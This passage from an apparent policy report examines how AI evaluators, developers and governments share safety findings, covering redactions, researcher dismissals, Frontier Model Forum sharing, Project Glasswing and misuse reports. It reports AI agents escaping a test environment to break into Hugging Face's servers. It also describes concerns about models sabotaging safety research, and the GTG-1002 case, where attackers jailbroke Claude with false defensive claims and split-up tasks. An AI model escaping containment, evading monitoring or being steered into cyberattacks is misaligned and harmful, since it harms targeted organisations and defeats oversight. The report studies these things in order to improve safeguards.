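The published terms do not give evaluators a right to take a finding to a government without the developer's consent. Anthropic's terms do not address this, and the conditions OpenAI has announced concern scope, publication, redaction and delay. The underlying contracts may allow such disclosures, and whistleblower laws may protect some of them even if a contract forbids them.

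An evaluator that is allowed to publish without approval can still reach officials that way. This works for a general conclusion, such as that a company's monitoring is weak, but works badly for the details of how a model could evade that monitoring. Officials might need those details, but nobody should post them online. Government institutes that test models under their own agreements might find the same weakness, though they don't necessarily see the same internal material.

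METR's right to comment on redactions helps a little. If METR says publicly that a conclusion depends on evidence it had to leave out, officials at least know what to ask the developer about. An explicit exception for governments would be simpler and would not require making anything public.

### What redaction removes

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data.

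METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some of the missing items were hard to describe without revealing them.

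Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since evidence of how a company sped up its research could show competitors how to do the same. Faster competitors could be both a safety problem and a commercial one, so outsiders can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction. The redactions are a serious loss because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers know which one METR settled on, but they can't check whether another fits better.

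Anthropic used a broader power here than the one it described in October. It could remove any non-public information from the assessment, whereas the October terms limit removals to agreed categories. METR started work two months before those terms appeared, which may explain the difference. If so, the November assessment doesn't show how narrow redactions will be under the new terms.

In March, METR (2026) commented on five redactions that Anthropic had made in an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic had justified four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. However, it objected to some of the reasons Anthropic gave. One passage supposedly removed to protect intellectual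 property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive.

Some redactions matter more than others. 春夏冬 reports that Jurkovic and colleagues, after reading the private version of the August report, urged Anthropic to publish four of the items it had removed. The private version gave real examples of worrying behaviour by models and showed how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After seeing them, the reviewers rated two ways models might sabotage safety research as riskier, and the monitoring as weaker, than the public evidence suggested.

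The public version of the same report also left out some of Anthropic's uncertainty. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds, and a reader judging that question would have wanted to know how unsure Anthropic was.

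### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

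OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) says the company told the *Journal* that they had mishandled such information outside its established procedures. On 9 October, OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The company added that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

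The researchers gave their own account in online posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which they published before OpenAI's statement of 9 October (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak wrote that he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

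Both accounts could be partly right. Talking to METR may have been Korbak's job, and he may still have broken a rule about how to do it. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what he shared and which rule OpenAI applied.

Whichever account is right, the case matters to evaluators because they rely on employees to explain data and point out problems. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety. Employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably also share less.

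### What independence requires

Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it for money or operations. METR comes close to meeting the financial part. It took no payment for its autumn assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic's models, falls further short because Anthropic pays it directly for the work. Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or a government to pay evaluators, but neither source of funding exists yet.

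Personal ties can also compromise an evaluator. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

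METR's published work is some evidence against the worry about personal ties. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. It published its original criticism alongside its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) so that readers could see what had changed. But both sides thought the risk was low in this case. METR might find it harder to publish a finding that could stop a product launch.

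The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the largest banks. Those officials have legal authority, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can't order it to change anything. METR's main leverage is publicity, including the embarrassment Anthropic would face if it ended the arrangement after a critical report.

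Publicity works best when other people can check the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If evaluators rely on private judgement, other researchers can't help develop those methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Cotra's objection is stronger for the broad judgements about risk that METR makes at Anthropic, where most of the evidence may stay private, than for jailbreaks, where a second evaluator can run the same prompts and count the successes.

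Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. Its list omits protection for the developer's employees who talk to them. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak openly, but this protects them less than a promise not to punish honest mistakes about what they could share. Developers already make a similar promise to outsiders who report security flaws in good faith, and could extend it to employees who answer an evaluator's questions.

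## How developers share findings with each other and with security firms

An evaluator's findings go first to the developer it tested, but other developers may need them just as much. Companies train their models in similar ways, so a jailbreak that works on one model may also work on a competitor's, though this is hard to predict. Hundreds of the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests were universal against Grok 4.5 but not against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can only find out whether a jailbreak works on its own model by testing it, which requires someone to share the prompt.

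Competition law gives rival developers a reason to hesitate, because it restricts what they may tell each other about their business and safety information can overlap with business plans. For example, a developer that tells a rival its next model is too good at cyberattacks to release before autumn also reveals something about its release schedule. Chris Meserole is executive director of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which has to satisfy its members' lawyers. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told Congress that companies need clear guidance on what they can share under antitrust and export control law.

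A full account of a jailbreak can also reveal how a classifier works or what an unreleased model can do. Developers may fear the lawsuits and reporting duties mentioned earlier, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing soon loses its value if they do.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed a voluntary agreement to share safety findings. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, FMF staff spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. They had also tried the simpler step of briefing members on work that one of them had already published. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the FMF helped alert researchers at the other companies.

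The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Flaws** that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data).
- **Threats** to the models themselves, including who might try to break in or manipulate them, and how.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

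Most findings from adversarial testing fit the first or last category. A criminal's use of a model to attack a hospital doesn't obviously fit any category, because the second covers only attacks on AI models themselves.

Companies may use what they receive only for nine safety and security purposes. They may use it to evaluate their own models, improve safeguards, fix vulnerabilities and develop models more safely. They may also use it to detect threats, monitor for misuse, prepare for incidents, conduct safety research and write internal safety policies. If the developer of Heron, the invented model from the earlier example, shared the water-pump jailbreak, a competitor could test its own model with it and train a classifier to catch it. The competitor would not be allowed to use the report to plan a rival product, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had, since engineers can't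 forget what they have learned about another company's model.

Sharing under the agreement is voluntary. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. The update did not include the number of jailbreaks shared, the names of the companies that had contributed or the number of weaknesses fixed as a result.

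The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) said in its May brief that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gave no examples or counts. It promised further updates over the coming months, but in September the February update was still the latest item on its news list. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the FMF proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks in November. The scale could make future counts more informative.

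### Non-members and governments

In February the FMF said it planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement and exploring what it could share with governments. It has not announced that any outside company or government has joined. The FMF has reason to be careful about admitting newcomers, because they would receive working attacks on its members' models. But while xAI remains outside, it may not learn about jailbreaks that its competitors have already fixed.

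Governments receive some findings from individual developers. Meserole told Congress that many developers have voluntary channels to the US government, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An official who relies on these channels hears from one company at a time and may not learn that the same jailbreak works on several models.

Three FMF members are also planning a standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by early 2027 and that it would operate without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the body is modeled on FINRA, the private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. With similar powers, it could require its members to warn each other about jailbreaks,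 which the FMF agreement does not require.

### How security firms get access

Security firms learn about frontier models mostly by using them. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of how well it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, as well as Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations received access.

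Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June 2026, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They are based in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water and healthcare. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*.

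Partners use Mythos mainly to find flaws in ordinary software rather than in the model itself. They also see firsthand what the model can do, while most outsiders have to rely on published tests. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. It later offered other customers' security teams the instructions and scanning tools that it and its partners had developed.

In return, partners agreed to share information and good practice with each other "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. The update it published after 45 days, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave mostly totals and a few examples. Cloudflare, for instance, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Anthropic said it couldn't describe most of the flaws until the software's makers had fixed them and users had installed the fixes.

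In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier of a broader scheme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
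| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 |

How much a firm can learn about a model depends heavily on its access tier. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks. The safeguards for ordinary customers blocked all 50 at the first prompt, and the Defense tier's safeguards blocked 46. The Red Team tier blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as without safeguards. A penetration-testing firm in that tier can therefore measure the model's full cyber abilities without a jailbreak.

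Firms need separate approval to use this access for clients. In Anthropic's managed service, clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have checked, not the model's raw answers. A bank could learn from its security firm that its payment system has a flaw, but it couldn't repeat the test. Most participants must also let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, so Anthropic can learn from firms' work even if they don't report back.

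OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. At the end of April it limited a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026). Meserole's testimony mentions the schemes at Anthropic and OpenAI but no equivalent at Google. Google is a Glasswing partner and had earlier used its AI agent, Big Sleep, to find about 20 unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software.

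Anthropic has contracted six other security firms to check the flaws that its models find in open-source software. The firms reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the volunteers or companies who maintain the software. Because they see the models' mistakes as well as their successes, they are unusually well placed to judge how good the models are at finding flaws.

### What the Glasswing figures count

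Anthropic said in October that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. The company put more than 33,000 of the total in the two most serious categories, based on a survey of only some of the partners, and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. If "impact" means the number of serious flaws, that would be at least 165,000, which is more than all the verified flaws Anthropic reported, so the estimate must include many that nobody has yet counted.

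Outsiders can't check most of these figures. As Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out, partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own software without listing them on Anthropic's public dashboard. The dashboard covers only open-source software, for which Anthropic (2026) gave these figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
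| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Anthropic reported 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws directly to maintainers without outside review, so some may not be real. The confirmed flaws include some that other people had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic considers the number of fixes a more reliable measure of impact, although it lags. About one in eight of the reported flaws had a fix.

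The security company VulnCheck is more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, because it uses the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger rather than the dashboard's total. It found 1,654 duplicates, and only two flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers were known to have exploited. The low number of exploited flaws is weak evidence that the findings are unimportant, since the project aims to fix flaws before attackers use them. VulnCheck's complaint that the reports overwhelm maintainers is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, and Anthropic acknowledged in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

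In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic has since partly addressed this objection for open-source software. Its ledger contains a hash for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Once Anthropic publishes the text, outsiders can use the hash to check that it hasn't been changed. There is no equivalent for flaws in partners' own products, which make up most of the 129,000.

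### Sharing centres in older industries

Other industries have information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, which collect warnings about attacks and pass them on to their members. Health-ISAC serves hospitals and other health organisations, and the Multi-State ISAC serves American state and local governments. An AI developer has more to lose by sharing than a hospital does, because reporting a jailbreak of its own model reveals a weakness in its product to competitors, while a hospital's warning about a criminal group mostly reveals information about the criminals.

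The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). As of July 2026, CyberScoop's latest coverage of the centre was still from February, and there is no public sign that the centre has opened since. Companies can already share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the government under a voluntary playbook that CISA (2025) published before the plan.

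Meserole advised Congress to improve existing channels, including the ISACs, before creating new ones, because people share more readily with those they already trust. This advice also suits the FMF, which runs one of those channels, but it has some practical support. In September the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the Multi-State ISAC to test how AI could help local governments defend themselves. The pilot gave OpenAI a way to reach hundreds of possible users of its findings without a new organisation, though its stated purpose is to improve cyber defence, not to pass on jailbreaks.

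Legal protection remains a problem even for established centres. Companies used to discuss attacks with the government through a council, CIPAC, which protected them from some legal risks. By July 2026, CISA had set up a replacement, ANCHOR-CI (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the new council's charter omits those protections. Health-ISAC's security chief, Errol Weiss, said that companies had relied on them to talk candidly. If hospitals hesitate to describe attacks on themselves without such protection, AI developers will probably hesitate at least as much to describe weaknesses in their own products.

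### Voluntary or compulsory

The FMF argues that voluntary sharing is generally better than compulsory reporting for near misses and early warnings. It is right that the two serve different purposes, since incident reports would miss most jailbreaks found in tests and wouldn't necessarily reach another developer's engineers. Developers therefore need to share findings with each other, but the FMF's argument doesn't show that they share enough voluntarily.

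FAR.AI's test results are one of the few outside clues about this sharing. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all belonged to the agreement for more than a year when FAR.AI published its leaderboard in July 2026, but FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for the other two companies' models. Sharing had evidently not brought the members' safeguards to a similar standard. Perhaps nobody had shared the relevant techniques, or Google had received them and decided that blocking them would also block too many harmless requests. Gemini did better than Grok, whose developer, xAI, isn't a member, but xAI may have invested less in safeguards.

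Glasswing shows the strengths and limits of a voluntary arrangement. Partners began finding and fixing flaws within weeks, faster than a legislature could have written a reporting rule. But seven months after launch, the public still had no full count of the flaws partners had fixed, and Anthropic's estimate of serious flaws relied on answers from only some partners.

The FMF could make its arrangement easier to judge, without revealing any attacks, by publishing how many jailbreaks members had shared, how many companies had tested their models against them and how long the fixes took. It could leave out company names, since the totals might embarrass a member that contributes little. Governments could also require these totals while leaving the exchange of prompts voluntary, as long as the rule made clear that sharing a jailbreak would not by itself count as reporting an incident.

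## How developers report misuse seen on their services

The arrangements between companies mostly cover findings from tests, but developers also learn about their models from how criminals, spies and propagandists use them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish some of what they find in threat intelligence reports, a format that security firms have long used to describe attackers and their methods.

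### From a suspicious account to a public report

An investigation usually starts when a classifier or other monitoring flags an unusual pattern. Investigators then look for connected accounts and for traces of the same people elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-written social media posts and led to a supposed expert institute in Israel, which had copied academic work and published a "sovereignty" index favorable to Russia.

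The developer also has to decide when to ban the accounts. A quick ban stops the user, but it also warns them, and investigators can no longer see what they are doing. Bans work less well when attackers use other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that connect a customer's software to a model. The hacker's traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners, who had done nothing wrong.

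Developers next need to tell victims and other companies about the misuse. A developer can sometimes see from an attacker's prompts which organisation is under attack, perhaps before the organisation knows. Anthropic contacted victims, authorities and industry partners after it found suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, using Claude. OpenAI gave Meta information about the false institute. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Meta then disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram and reported that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers on academic websites.

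Publication is the last step and can come months after the misuse. Anthropic's September report, for example, covers cases going back to December 2025. Anyone who needs to stop an attack in progress therefore depends on a private warning. The public report mainly helps other developers and defenders recognise the same methods later, and intelligence and cyber agencies can use it in their own assessments.

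### What misuse shows that a test can't

A misuse case shows that somebody used a model against a real target, with the errors and delays that involved, whereas a test measures what the model does under conditions the tester chose. Misuse cases can also show safeguards working in practice. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for example, describes ChatGPT refusing to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying.

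Nobody can rerun a misuse case. Nor can anyone calculate a success rate from these cases, because the developer doesn't know how many attackers it missed. Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic described its September cases as the most notable and novel it had found, not typical ones. If next year's report contains twice as many cases, the cause could be more misuse, better detection or a different choice of what to publish.

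A lack of cases is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and pointed to their safeguards as an explanation. This fits the test results for Fable 5, but Fable 5 had been out for less than three of those nine months, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

Attackers also combine tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that one Chinese influence operator used AI models from more than one company. In such cases, each developer sees only part of the operation and cannot easily judge how much its own model contributed.

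### The GTG-1002 case

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is probably the most disputed report of this kind. Anthropic wrote that in mid-September 2025 it had detected a spying operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

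The attackers persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms running defensive tests. Their software also split the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself.

Claude mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

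Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the volume and pace of requests, which reached several per second. No person types that fast, so this is strong evidence that software was running the attack. It is weaker evidence for the percentage, because Anthropic did not explain what it had counted. The human share of the sequence above would be between 1 and 14 percent if measured by time, but much larger if measured by important decisions. Anthropic also thought the group had handed its access to other teams, and it could not have measured any work those teams did without Claude.

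Claude also gave the attackers passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A test that records only whether a model agrees to help would not detect them.

Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It also informed industry partners, and published its report in November, about two months after detecting the operation. Anthropic did not name the authorities or partners, give the date of any warning, or make clear whether all 30 targets received one. These dates matter most where the law sets a deadline for reporting.

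Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude, but thought the GTG-1002 case probably reflected how attackers were using other frontier models too. In its September 2026 report, it wrote that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that free software now reproduced much of it. This suggests that the case was not a one-off, although most of the evidence again comes from Claude users.

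### Objections from security researchers

Many critics complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or file names, that defenders can search for in their systems. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted by CyberScoop, also wrote that the attackers' techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer.

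Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that others doubted the 90% figure. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted one consultant who described Anthropic's paper as "90% Flex 10% Value".

Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, and had not wanted to give them to the general public. Private sharing is reasonable for the organisations that received the indicators, but it does not help a ministry or chemical company that did not receive them, and independent researchers cannot check Anthropic's account.

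Beaumont's two complaints weaken each other a little. If existing security products already catch the attackers' tools, publishing indicators would not have improved defences much. It would mainly have let outsiders verify Anthropic's account. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the indicators, such as protecting victims or an official investigation. Hiding them from the attackers is a less convincing reason, since Anthropic had already banned their accounts and publicly described the operation.

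The attribution to China is also hard to check. A commentary in SC Media pointed out that Anthropic had expressed "high confidence" in it without explaining its method, and that no government intelligence agency had yet publicly confirmed it. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic called the operation "a suspected state-sponsored campaign", which sounds more cautious, though it also used "suspected" for other groups there.

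SC Media calculated that a handful of successes among 30 targets is a success rate of roughly 10 to 17 percent. The targets may have been well defended, or the AI may have been less effective than Anthropic's account suggests. Nobody can tell how much Claude added without knowing how well skilled human attackers would have done against the same targets.

Anthropic has since disclosed more about other groups. Its September 2026 report lists indicators for several cases, including attackers' internet addresses, Telegram groups and the places where they sent stolen data.

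One of those cases also has support from another company. Anthropic linked a group it calls GTG-20006 to Russian espionage and found more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group broke into companies that run hotel WiFi and directed guests to malware. According to Anthropic, Microsoft's threat researchers had described the same method in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic added that the group used AI to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Outsiders have much better reason to believe an account when two companies with different data describe the same activity than they had with GTG-1002.

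### How the 2026 reports compare

| Company | Reports in 2026 | Main evidence | Sharing described by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September | Use of Claude | With authorities and industry partners, "where appropriate" |
| OpenAI | February, June, August, September, October | Use of its own models, plus related websites and social media | With the relevant authorities in both October cases |
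| Google | February, May, September, November | Use of Gemini, investigations of break-ins, its own research | With the wider security and AI community |
| Microsoft | July (CaptiveCrunch) | The attackers' method of theft and of delivering malware | – |

Anthropic's September report was its first large collection of cases since GTG-1002. OpenAI has moved towards shorter reports on one or two cases. After its Russian case in August, it published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* on 30 September. The report describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, which could help someone build a competing model. Short reports can appear sooner than a collection, but even this one came almost three months after the earliest activity OpenAI saw, in the first week of July.

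OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* followed on 8 October. It covers a Russian operation that used a false research centre in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed articles under invented journalists' names. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the two campaigns 5 and 4 on a six-point severity scale, and that it had not previously reported any campaign it considered high-impact.

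The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to produce the propaganda itself. The reports gave OpenAI an unusually close view of the operation, but they may have overstated its success, since people reporting to a boss have a reason to exaggerate.

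Google's evidence is broader, covering other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini. Its Threat Intelligence Group published the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) in February, with further editions in May, September and November. For the May edition, Google also drew on the work of Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins for clients. Investigators in a victim's network can find attacks that used a competitor's model or a downloaded one, but they usually find the attacker's code without the conversation that produced it, so the AI's role is harder to establish.

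In May, Google reported a zero-day exploit, meaning code that attacks a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. Google wrote in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it believed the attacker had developed the exploit with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thought its discovery of the exploit might have prevented this. In a September case, an attacker entered a victim's cloud account and tried to run AI models there at the victim's expense. Google disabled accounts connected with several such campaigns and used what it saw to improve its models' safety systems, according to IT Brief Australia.

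Microsoft, like Google, sells email and cloud services that attackers often try to break into. When it investigates an attack on its customers, it can observe the attack regardless of which AI model the attacker used, if any.

The companies disclose much less about their contact with governments. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) says the company reports its disruptions partly to support efforts by the US and its allies against such misuse. But phrases such as "relevant authorities" and "where appropriate" don't specify which body a company told, when, or in how much detail.

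Anthropic's September report describes Chinese-speaking operators who used Claude to find several unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product. Anthropic mentions banning accounts and adding monitoring. It would be useful to know whether the product's maker also learned of the vulnerabilities, since the operators could still exploit them after losing access to Claude. For each case, developers could state what kind of organization they warned and how soon, without revealing names.

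Commercial interests may also affect which cases a company publicises. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if the public associated this complaint with foreign propaganda. OpenAI did call the debate legitimate, and its attribution of the accounts may well be right. Still, readers have reason to want independent evidence of the campaign's reach.

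### How misuse cases and tests inform each other

Many tests put one forbidden request at a time to a model, as FAR.AI did with its 360 harmful requests. A model could refuse them all and still help a group like GTG-1002, whose requests looked like ordinary security work. Testers could better test for this kind of misuse by posing as a user who falsely claims to have permission and giving the model a long series of harmless-looking tasks that add up to an attack. They would then record whether the model or the developer's monitoring detected the attack, and when.

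The results of such a test can help the developer catch real attackers. If testers run the mock attack on a practice network, every request in the log belongs to it. The developer can study the pace and order of those requests and search its live service for similar patterns. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 only after sustained activity, and a mock attack could show whether earlier detection is possible. After the case, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems for detecting autonomous attacks early.

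Genuine security testers produce much the same pattern, so a system that detects it will also flag them. A developer can reduce this problem by checking testers' identities before giving them access, as Anthropic now does in its Cyber Verification Program. The model then does not have to judge whether a stranger's claim is true.

Anthropic reports that some groups of attackers try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated evaluation system into revealing the vendor's API keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but did not get it.

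## How government institutes test models by agreement

Government institutes are among the few outsiders who can use a frontier model with its safeguards switched off. The US CAISI and the UK AISI test models under voluntary agreements with developers. When an institute finds a weakness, its government knows about it from the start, whereas a bounty participant or outside evaluator may need the developer's permission to warn officials. Other developers, security firms and the public may still not be told about it.

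### The agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in 2023 and the Trump administration renamed CAISI in 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

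SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) says every major American developer now takes part, but NIST did not name Meta. The addition of xAI matters because xAI doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum. With access to five companies' models, CAISI could check whether a jailbreak that works on one company's model also works on the others. It isn't publicly known whether the agreements would let CAISI warn the other four companies.

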